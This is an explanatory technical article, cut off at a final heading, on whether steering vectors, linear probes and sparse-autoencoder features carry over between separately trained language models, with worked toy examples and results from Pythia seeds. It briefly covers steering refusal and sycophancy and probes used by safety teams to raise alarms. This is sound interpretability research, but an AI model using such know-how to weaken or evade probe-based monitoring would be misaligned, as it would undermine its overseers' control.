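# How consistently steering vectors, probes and feature edits behave across independently trained language models

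## Steering vectors, probes and features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Researchers can read those lists, for instance to tell whether a text is a favorable film review. They can also alter them while the model runs, so that a review it is writing turns from favorable to negative halfway through. Most of this work relies on three tools. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's own to change what it writes. A probe is a formula that uses the model's numbers to score how strongly a concept is present. A sparse autoencoder splits the numbers into components, called features, which a researcher can inspect and adjust one at a time.

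Steering vectors, probes and features are all derived from measurements on one trained model. A second model will have different internal numbers, even if it is trained with the same program on the same text. Only experiments can show whether a tool made for one model does anything useful in the other.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers, the embedding, for each token. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Each part computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the existing one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,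 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation, usually written h, is the content of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

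The axes of this space are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So two models can give identical answers while representing the same information along different axes.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but that output depends nonlinearly on the layer's input. If someone adds a vector at layer 10, the outputs of the layers after it change too, so the stream at layer 20 is not simply the old total plus that vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, works through the algebra and concludes that the architecture guarantees nothing about the effect of an added vector. Evidence that steering works therefore has to come from experiments.

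### Directions as concepts

The usual reason to expect that adding a vector will have a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds, the difference between the activations for a warm review and a cold one is roughly the same vector whatever the film. Word embeddings gave an early example, since the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version of the hypothesis, in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

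Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of the linear representation hypothesis in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In the strong form, every feature a network uses is a direction, while in the weak form, some features are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Steering and probing need only the weak form, which is hard to refute, but evidence that one concept is a direction in one model does not establish the same for another concept or another model.

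Sentiment is among the better-studied cases. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, using template reviews filled in with positive or negative adjectives and verbs. When they removed this direction from a model's activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real film reviews. But the direction depended on the method they used to find it. In one Pythia model, they took the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative texts, then swapped the component along that direction between the two kinds of text. This reversed the model's preferred answer in about 82% of cases on the templates and 17% on real reviews. With a direction found by a more elaborate optimization, the swap reversed the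 answer in 100% of cases on the templates and 54% on real reviews.

Results in newer models are similarly mixed. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote favorable and unfavorable versions of the same events and compared activations in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Within each model, the average sentiment difference on new events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the direction found on the training events (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). For a single pair of texts, though, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared difference, and part of the remainder varied with tone and intended audience. Du and colleagues made these comparisons within each model, so the results don't show whether Llama's direction has a counterpart in Gemma.

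### Steering with a mean difference

The commonest steering vector takes little work to make. A researcher collects texts with the concept and texts without it, runs them all through the model, and records the activation at one chosen layer. The vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Then, while the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation at that layer with

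h' = h + a·v

where a is the strength. The model's weights stay as they were.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two favorable reviews have activations (2, 3) and (4, 1), which average to (3, 2). Two unfavorable reviews have activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 1). The sentiment vector is the difference between the averages, v = (2, 1). If a new unfavorable review has activation (1, 0), steering with a = 1 moves it to (3, 1), among the favorable ones, and a = −1 would move it in the opposite direction. Steering with a = 10 moves it to (21, 10), far from any activation the later layers received in training.

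*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". Adding the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts changed its continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over many pairs of multiple-choice answers to reduce noise, and applied the method to traits such as sycophancy and refusal. The effect was strongest around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model, and large multipliers degraded the text. A direction transferred to another model may therefore have no effect, or degrade the text, unless the layer and strength are suitable for that model.

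Steering vectors are also unreliable in the model they were made from. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviors on Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors had the intended effect on average, but about a third of individual test samples moved the opposite way, and this share ranged from 3 to 50% depending on the behavior. A vector's poor result in a second model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a vector made in that second model performs there.

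### Reading with a linear probe

A probe leaves the activation alone and scores it:

s = w·h

Here w is a list of weights, one per entry of h, and the dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Most probes also include a constant. Researchers usually find w with logistic regression, which looks for weights that separate labeled examples of the two kinds. The idea of fitting such classifiers at each layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers deliberately keep probes linear. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that match no direction in the residual stream.

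The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1.0 for perfect ranking.

In the toy model with w = (2, 1), two new favorable reviews, (1, 2) and (3, 1), score 4 and 7, and two new unfavorable ones, (1, 3) and (1, 0), score 5 and 2. The favorable review scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC requires no threshold, which is convenient in research, but it slightly overstates how well a probe works in practice, because anyone who uses a probe to raise alarms has to pick a threshold. In a new model, a probe could keep its ranking while every score shifted past the old threshold.

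The toy probe has the same entries as the toy steering vector, which is fairly realistic. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a mean difference directly as a probe to predict whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.991 between the mean-difference direction for sentiment and the weights of a logistic regression.

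Steering vectors and probes are nevertheless different kinds of object, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a second network is identical to the toy one except that its first entry is always twice as large, the favorable and unfavorable averages become (6, 2) and (2, 1), so the steering vector becomes (4, 1). The probe, however, has to become w = (1, 1) to give the same scores as before. In general, if a matrix A turns one model's activations into the other's, the steering vector becomes Av, while the probe becomes the inverse transpose of A times w. These rules agree when A is a pure rotation but differ when it stretches some directions more than others, so anyone who moves a direction between models has to know whether it is a steering vector or a probe.

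### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A researcher has to choose a concept before computing a mean difference or training a probe. A sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on a large collection of one model's activations, needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions that researchers interpret afterwards.

Its encoder computes one coefficient for each dictionary entry, in the standard form

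fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

which amounts to a probe with everything below zero cut off. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary directions dᵢ:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so the dictionary describes each activation with only a few entries, even though it has many more entries than the activation has dimensions.

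Give the toy model three entries: favorable sentiment with direction (2, 1), talk of films with (0, 1), and formal tone with (1, −1). The activation (4, 3) is then two parts sentiment, one part films and no formality. To edit a feature is to change its coefficient and pass the change back to the model:

h' = h + (new coefficient − old coefficient)·dᵢ

Changing sentiment from 2 to 0 subtracts (4, 2) and leaves (0, 1), while changing it to 4 gives (8, 5). Such an edit is a steering step whose size depends on how much of the feature was already in the activation. Adding only the difference to h, instead of replacing h with ĥ, keeps whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

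In the best-known edit of this kind, recounted by Lee and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and raised its coefficient, which steered the model's text toward the bridge. Comparing features across models is further complicated because the features in a dictionary are numbered arbitrarily and, as Yao and colleagues note, the sparsity penalty reduces but does not generally remove the freedom to choose a different dictionary. Researchers also use "feature" loosely for any direction that represents a concept, whether or not it comes from an autoencoder.

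### Seeds, sizes and developers

Training starts from random weights and feeds in text in a random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so training again with only the seed changed produces a different model.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten such runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Accuracy was generally similar from seed to seed, apart from two runs at the largest size whose training had gone through sudden spikes in error. Agreement on individual questions was looser. By Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, it settled at about 0.5. Models with nearly equal scores were getting partly different questions right.

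Their internal axes are even less likely to match. Suppose a second seed produced the toy network rotated by 90 degrees, so that the sentiment vector (2, 1) became (−1, 2). Adding the old vector (2, 1) in the new network would not change its sentiment score, because the two vectors are at right angles. Networks trained from real seeds may not differ by a simple rotation, and finding out how they differ takes experiments. Few sets of models are available for this. Of the earlier collections that van der Wal and colleagues list, one has 25 BERT models and another has ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes. Ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also exist but have not been released.

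Independently trained models can also differ more widely. Models of two sizes from one developer usually share a design and much of their training data, but their activations tend to have different numbers of dimensions, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other's activations without some conversion. They may also have different numbers of layers, so layer 13 in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Models from different developers can differ in training text, tokenization and later tuning all at once.

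A fine-tuned model is not independent of the original, because fine-tuning starts from the original's weights and the copy inherits its directions in activation space. Panickssery and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B with vectors from the base version, most successfully between layers 10 and 15. This is useful to anyone who maintains a single line of models, but it is weak evidence about models trained from different random weights.

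Most of what researchers know about these tools comes from small models with public weights. The table of evidence that Lee and colleagues compiled repeatedly lists GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its only closed commercial system is Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, aiming for conclusions that would hold beyond a single model. The systems that most need controlling are larger, and outsiders cannot see their activations. New models also regularly replace old ones, a problem that Lee and colleagues note physicists do not face when studying the universe. A safety team that has spent months validating a probe or a steering vector must then decide whether to reuse it unchanged, fit a map that translates it to the new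 model, or repeat the whole procedure.

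## What it means for an intervention to be consistent across models

The safety team can copy the intervention unchanged, translate it or re-derive it. Translation uses an alignment map, a linear function (usually plus a constant) that predicts the new model's activations from the old model's on the same text. To re-derive the intervention, the team runs labeled texts through the new model and computes a new mean difference or trains a new probe. A direction is native if it was estimated in the model that will use it.

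Copying, translation and re-derivation are all called transfer, but they test different things. Copying works only if the two models happen to use the same coordinates. Translation needs a map that sends the concept's direction in one model to a useful direction in the other. Re-derivation requires only that the method works in each model.

Copying the sentiment vector (2, 1) into the rotated toy network did nothing, but the other two methods both succeed. A map fitted on paired activations recovers the rotation and turns (2, 1) into (−1, 2), which works. Re-derivation finds the same vector without a map, because the favorable reviews average (−2, 3) in the rotated network and the unfavorable ones average (−1, 1), a difference of (−1, 2). Each network has a sentiment direction that works perfectly in that network, so a failed copy is no evidence that the second model lacks the concept.

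### Translating a vector and translating a probe

Write the map from model A to model B as

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit such maps on neutral text, without labels for the concept they want to transfer. The translated steering vector is M·v, as with an exact matrix, because the constant b cancels. The inverse-transpose rule for probes fails when the two models' activations have different dimensions, because the fitted map then has no inverse, so they fit a separate reverse map, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. The old score w·h_A then becomes (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, and Nᵀw is the translated probe.

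Comparing interventions across models also requires deciding which layers correspond. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that models differ in the depth at which information emerges as well as in their coordinates. Earlier work mostly paired layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 8 of 16 with layer 16 of 32. A translation can therefore fail because of a poor choice of layer, even when a good map exists at another layer.

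### Where one way works and another fails

Copying a vector requires no data. In a fine-tuned version of the original model, where the coordinates have barely changed, a copied vector could easily outperform one re-derived from a few noisy examples. Copying was enough when Panickssery and colleagues successfully steered a chat model with vectors from its base version.

Translation is useful when the new model has no labeled examples, which makes re-derivation impossible. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a method that extracts a direction in several source models, expresses each one relative to a shared set of anchor activations, and averages the results. It then rebuilds the direction in the new model using only that model's anchor activations. Re-derivation can also be difficult when the labels depend on the model's own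 behavior, since a model that rarely gives a certain kind of answer produces few examples of it.

Re-derivation can succeed where translation fails, because a translation map is fitted only to a particular set of texts. If sentiment hardly varies in those texts, the map may shrink the sentiment direction or turn it into a useless one. Sadeghi and Becker's maps did fit the concept texts less well than the neutral ones. Re-derivation avoids this problem because it computes a new mean difference without using a map.

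### The sign and the size of the effect

A moved vector matches the native one in the weakest sense if it pushes behavior in the same direction. Researchers often score this as a win rate, the share of cases in which the effect has the intended sign. A win rate doesn't account for the size of the effects, so a vector that gains 1 point on 70 prompts and loses 3 points on the other 30 wins 70% of the time but makes things worse on average. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a study of twenty model pairs by Ayushi Agarwal that found a win rate of 71.0% at the best strength for each pair, but a mean effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength.

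Win rates also need a baseline. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) rotated an activation from an English model into a German one and counted a success whenever this raised the log-probability of the English model's answer. An irrelevant change that raised or lowered the probability at random would succeed about half the time.

The transfer ratio measures size:

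transfer ratio = effect of the moved vector in B ÷ effect of B's native vector

A ratio of 1 means the moved vector does as well as the native one, and 0.5 means half as well. For probes, Sadeghi and Becker subtract chance from both AUROCs first:

probe ratio = (AUROC of the moved probe − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC of the native probe − 0.5)

If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and a moved one has 0.50, which is chance level, dividing the second by the first gives 0.53. That ratio could be misread as half the performance. Subtracting 0.50 from both scores before dividing gives a corrected ratio of 0.

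The ratio can be a perfect 1 even when neither vector is worth using, as when the native vector and the moved one each shift behavior by only 2 points. The ratio can also mislead when it measures something other than the target behavior. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports ratios of 1.8 to 10 for vectors copied between seeds of a small Pythia model. It measured the total change in the model's predictions, so the high ratios mean that the copied vectors disrupted the second model more than its own vectors did, not that they controlled sentiment better. Studies should therefore report the native and moved effects beside the ratio, in units of the behavior that someone wants to change.

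### How hard to push

An intervention's effect grows with strength and then levels off or collapses, so the ratio between two effects also depends on the strength at which they are measured. Pinto tested vectors that induce or suppress refusal at a range of strengths, comparing their effects in ordinary chat with their effects in a tool-using agent built on the same model. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of agent effect to chat effect was 10.05 at one strength and 0.84 at another. All five cases that Pinto could score had ratios above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

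A more basic problem in comparing models is that their activations can differ greatly in scale, so the same raw intervention strength means different things. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance of an activation entry among texts of one class was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which makes Gemma's standard deviation roughly 600 to 800 times as large. An intervention strong enough to overwhelm Llama's activations could have almost no effect in Gemma. Someone comparing the models at equal raw strength would then wrongly conclude that the intervention doesn't transfer, when it was only too weak in Gemma.

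The usual remedy is to state strength relative to the size of the activation. Sadeghi and Becker steer with

h' = h + a·‖h‖·w

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and w has length 1, so a = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation itself. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses nearly the same quantity, dividing the length of the added vector by the average length of unsteered activations at that layer.

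Dividing by activation size removes most of the problem, but not all. Pinto estimated the strength at which each vector reached half its full effect in chat. Across six combinations of model and behavior, the raw values differed by a factor of 479. Dividing by activation size reduced that to 21.7. Nearly all of the remaining difference came from Gemma, as the other five combinations differed by a factor of only 2.7. Sadeghi and Becker likewise used relative strengths ten times smaller in Gemma than in the other two models.

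Testing each model at a range of strengths is safer, reporting the full curve of effect against strength or at least the strength needed for half the full effect. If a translated vector matches the native one only at four times the strength, some of the effect has still transferred, but an operator who kept the old setting would get much weaker control.

### Measuring the side effect

A harder push also does more damage. To compare vectors fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measure how much each one changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences that have nothing to do with the concept:

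K = average over neutral texts of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much steering changes a model's next-token predictions. It is the sum of p₀·ln(p₀/p₁) over all tokens, where p₀ is a token's probability without steering and p₁ is its probability with steering. It is 0 when steering changes none of these probabilities. If a model splits its prediction evenly between two words and steering makes the split 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.02. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.51. One comparison of probing and steering directions adjusts each vector's strength until the KL divergence is the same for all of them, so that a vector doesn't score higher merely because it disturbs the model more.

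Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance. For small pushes, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the approximation

K ≈ ½·c²·vᵀFv

where c is the strength and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of vᵀFv. This is why Luo and colleagues match directions on K.

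But K is measured only on the neutral text, and Sadeghi and Becker warn that interventions with equal K may disrupt a particular task by different amounts. Raj selected steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within 3 percentage points, but the same settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 10.2 points on average. That drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. A moved vector with the same K as the native one might still do more damage on other tasks, so side effects should also be measured on the tasks the model is meant to do.

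### Which inputs change

Two vectors can have the same average effect and the same K while acting on different inputs. For example, out of 100 harmful requests, the native vector might make the model refuse numbers 1 to 40 and the translated vector numbers 41 to 80. The transfer ratio would be 1, even though the two vectors make the model refuse entirely different requests.

Some disagreement of this kind comes from differences between the models themselves. Sadeghi and Becker found only moderate agreement among Llama, Qwen and Gemma on which trivia questions they could not answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65. We should therefore not expect a vector for "I don't know" to affect the same questions in all three.

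Changing the form of a question can matter as much as changing its content. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering vectors had an average standardized effect of 4.94 with the original coding of the answers and about zero with the coding reversed. Two models could look consistent in one answer format and differ in another. A test of consistency therefore has to use more than one format and compare results input by input, not just on average.

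### Subtracting a random direction

Any sufficiently large intervention changes what a model does. Unless an experiment also tests a random vector of the same size, it may show only the effect of disturbing the model. The figures in this table are invented.

| Vector added to the new model | Shift in behavior (points) | Shift minus random | Ratio, nothing subtracted | Ratio, random subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
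| Native | 40 | 31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Translated | 24 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Random | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The plain transfer ratio is 24/40 = 0.60. Subtracting the random effect from both shifts lowers it to (24 − 9)/(40 − 9) = 0.48. Without this correction, a meaningless vector would score 9/40, nearly a quarter of the native effect. Subtraction assumes that the disturbance and the concept's effect add together, which may not hold at high strengths, so it is best to report all three raw shifts (native, translated and random). *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compares these three kinds of steering side by side.

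The effects of random vectors vary a good deal. On questions that Llama, Qwen and Gemma had been wrong and unsure about, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering toward "unknown" raised the rate of declining to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same K raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. A random vector can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered a model's stories toward or away from social events, a random direction lowered the score by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. If the random vector in the table had shifted behavior by −9, subtracting that shift would have raised the translated vector's ratio to 33/49, or 0.67.

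One random vector is a weak control because another draw might behave differently. Raj used 20 per setting for two kinds of control. The kind of control also matters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the real one, so beating it shows only that the real direction isn't arbitrary.

A tougher control keeps the original pairs of examples but randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as positive before averaging. Luo and colleagues found that the resulting vector can be too similar to the real one to be a good control. When the pairs all differ in much the same way, the shuffled vector still points in roughly the same or the opposite direction. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. All four that beat the real vector's average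 effect had similarities above 0.8, so they were slightly altered copies of the vector they were supposed to test.

Luo and colleagues also drew random vectors from the space spanned by the eight directions in which that model's activations varied most. At equal K, the top 5% of these vectors had effects above 3.8, compared with 2.3 for unrestricted random vectors. The real vector had an effect of 4.2. This matters for translated vectors because a map fitted by regression tends to send any vector toward directions in which the target model's activations vary a lot. Random vectors passed through the same map would therefore be a fairer baseline for a translated vector than random vectors drawn directly in the target model.

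### Similar representations, different effects

Much of the evidence that models resemble each other involves no intervention. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of texts, ignoring rotations and overall scale. Zhou and colleagues found a CKA of 0.82 between separately trained English and German models. Because a few high-variance components can dominate CKA, they also tested whether a rotated activation changed the German model's answers. In McCann's experiments, the two kinds of test gave opposite results. At least 98% of the features in two seeds' dictionaries had a match, but an autoencoder copied from one seed reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant guess would.

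Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, even within one model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared steering vectors made from different datasets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 but didn't affect behavior. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector that didn't align with the others still worked on another dataset. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that steering vectors learned for the same task in the same model had low similarity when only the training seed changed.

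The best evidence that cosine similarity predicts a vector's effect comes from Luo and colleagues. Among their shuffled vectors, similarity to the real vector had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect, but those vectors all came from the same examples and had the same K. Raj found a correlation of just 0.29 between the similarity of vectors for two different behaviors, such as refusal and sycophancy, and how far steering one behavior changes the other. Cosine similarity thus predicts a vector's effect reasonably well near a direction already known to work, but poorly elsewhere. A translated vector very different from the native one may still work, and testing this requires running it in the new model.

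## Copying a steering vector unchanged into another model

A steering vector can be copied unchanged between any two models of the same width. Copying often works between models derived from the same trained network. If the models started from different random weights, the copied vector should do almost nothing useful, because nothing in training determines in advance which direction of the residual stream will represent which concept.

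### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

Elhage and colleagues' point about rotating the residual stream takes only a few lines of algebra. An MLP reads the stream through a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function g, and writes the result back through a matrix W_out:

h_new = h + W_out·g(W_in·h)

Pick any rotation Q. Replace h with Qh, W_in with W_in·Qᵀ, and W_out with Q·W_out. Because QᵀQ is the identity, the MLP computes the same g(W_in·h) as before, and the new total is

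Qh + Q·W_out·g(W_in·h) = Q·h_new

So the next layer receives a rotated version of its original input, and the same substitution works there and in attention. Rotating the embeddings at the start and undoing the rotation at the end leaves every next-token probability unchanged.

The training loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it is the same for every rotated version of the model. The starting weights usually come from a normal distribution, under which a rotated set of weights is exactly as likely as the original. Plain gradient descent from the rotated weights would produce a rotated version of the same final model. A new seed is therefore as likely to produce any rotated version of a model as any other, and the sentiment direction in one seed gives no information about the sentiment direction in the next.

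### Normalization and the optimizer

Real transformers depart from this argument in two places, the first of which is normalization. Before each part reads the residual stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. Rotation doesn't change an activation's size, so the divisor stays the same, but rotation can change the result of the multiplication because each gain belongs to a particular entry. If the first entry has a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 1, a 90-degree rotation moves the content of the first entry to the second, where it is no longer doubled.

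The fix is to multiply the gains into the next matrix and set them all to 1, which leaves the function unchanged. McCann therefore lists rotation as a symmetry of the toy transformer only when the gains have been folded in this way. Pythia models use a slightly different normalization that also subtracts the average entry. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal and leaves the others free to rotate.

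The optimizer is a more serious complication. Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Rotation mixes the weights, so Adam started from rotated weights will not follow a rotated version of the original training path. Adam can therefore favor some axes over others, and the final coordinates need not be uniformly random even though every rotated version of the model computes the same function.

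Copying a steering vector unchanged would be unreliable even if every model placed sentiment on a single axis. Adam treats all entries of the activation vector alike, so renumbering them, along with their gains, remains an exact symmetry of training. Sentiment might be entry 17 in one seed and entry 403 in another, and a copied vector would then push on the wrong entry.

### Fitting the rotation

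If two models do differ by a rotation, their activations on the same text are enough to find it. Put one model's activations in the rows of a matrix A and the other's in the rows of B, with one row per token, and subtract each model's average. The Procrustes rotation is

R = the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes ‖A·O − B‖²

where the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect but never stretch. The answer has a closed form: compute the singular value decomposition AᵀB = U·S·Vᵀ, discard S, which holds the stretching, and set R = U·Vᵀ.

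In two dimensions, one can calculate the best rotation from one model's activations to another's almost by hand. For example, four texts might have activations (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (0, −5) in the first model, and (4, 4), (−4, 2), (−4, −4) and (4, −2) in the second. The tangent of the best angle is the sum of x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ over the texts, divided by the sum of x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, where x is the first model's activation and y the second's. The sums here are 80 and 60, so the angle is about 53 degrees. This rotation sends (5, 0) to (3, 4) and (0, 5) to (−4, 3). Each prediction misses the actual activation by 1 because the second model's activations are not an exact rotation of the first's.

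The same rotation turns the steering vector (2, 1) into (0.4, 2.2). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so even an unrotated copy would push partly in the right direction. A random rotation rarely leaves this much overlap in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a randomly rotated copy of it averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.044 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m.

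If the effect depends only on the vector's component along the native direction, a typical copy would have about 4% of the native effect, and half of all copies would steer the wrong way. Raising the strength 23-fold would restore the full effect of a typical copy with the right sign, but it would also add a perpendicular component 23 times as long as the native vector, which would probably ruin the text. The problem is worse in wider models, with the standard deviation falling to 0.016 at 4,096 dimensions.

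### Nine seeds of Pythia and a toy model

McCann, an independent researcher, tested the rotation account at two scales. The smaller model is a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It reads strings made of three kinds of bracket and outputs, at every position, the bracket's type, its nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. McCann trained five seeds that shared the same frozen input and output weights, and five that shared no weights. The larger models are the nine additional 70-million-parameter Pythia seeds released by van der Wal and colleagues.

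The main test used sparse autoencoders. McCann trained one on a first seed, ran it on the activations of another, and measured the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) ÷ (squared distance from the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average activation scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two seeds, rotated the second seed's activations into the first seed's coordinates, and ran the same autoencoder again.

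| Models compared | Explained variance, copied | Explained variance, after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy seeds with no shared weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The ranges cover different points in the network. In Pythia, the copied autoencoder had a negative score everywhere from the output of the third layer onward. Rotation, which used one matrix per pair of models, corrected most of this severe failure. Its weakest result came at the input to the first layer, where the activations vary in only a few directions.

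The fitted rotations were also large. A standard measure of how far R is from doing nothing is its distance from the identity matrix I:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·(sum of R's diagonal entries)

For a random rotation, the diagonal entries nearly cancel, so the distance from the identity matrix should be close to √(2d), or 32.00 at 512 dimensions. McCann measured an average of 31.99 over 56 combinations of seed pair and location. Even the nearest renumbering of the axes was 29.6 away, about the same as for a random matrix, so the difference between seeds was not just a reordering of the axes.

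This is good evidence that separately trained Pythia models don't share coordinates, so a vector copied from one to another should fail. McCann draws a much stronger conclusion, that the models compute the same function up to a random rotation.

### Is the difference only a rotation?

The match with a random rotation can't establish that stronger conclusion. The Procrustes formula always returns an orthogonal matrix, and for two unrelated sets of activations, that matrix would usually look random too. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference (p = 1.000). But eigenvalues give a matrix's angles of rotation, which don't show whether it maps a concept's direction in one model to that concept's direction in the other.

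The recovered explained variance is better evidence, because it requires the main directions of variation in the two seeds to line up on the same tokens, but it is weaker evidence about individual features. As a baseline, McCann gave the toy model's autoencoders random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and they reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder that reconstructs noise this well will also reconstruct any activations with roughly the same mean and covariance, whether or not its features mean the same thing in both models.

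A more demanding test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. On the Pythia seeds, McCann ran one autoencoder on both models' activations and correlated each feature's coefficients across tokens. The average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation, depending on the location, and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Even at 0.44, a feature's activity in one seed accounts for only about a fifth of the variance of its activity in the other. In the toy seeds with shared input and output weights, the correlations after rotation were 0.27 to 0.74, against 0.96 or more for a seed compared with itself.

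Some of the shortfall may come from poor autoencoders rather than real differences between the models. McCann trained and evaluated each Pythia autoencoder on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in all. That is very little text for a dictionary of 4,096 entries, so the learned features are likely to be noisy.

The toy model allows a check that doesn't depend on autoencoders. If two seeds were rotated copies of each other, disabling a given attention head or MLP should do the same damage in both once the parts are matched up. McCann disabled ten components one at a time in the seeds with shared input and output weights. The seeds' outputs were almost identical, but the damage in one seed had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage in another. The weights didn't match after alignment either. McCann attributes this to the activations being equivalent up to rotation while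 the weights that produce them are not. A steering vector takes effect through the weights of later layers, so two models could represent sentiment in perfectly matching directions and still respond differently when steered along them.

### Dictionaries that match too well

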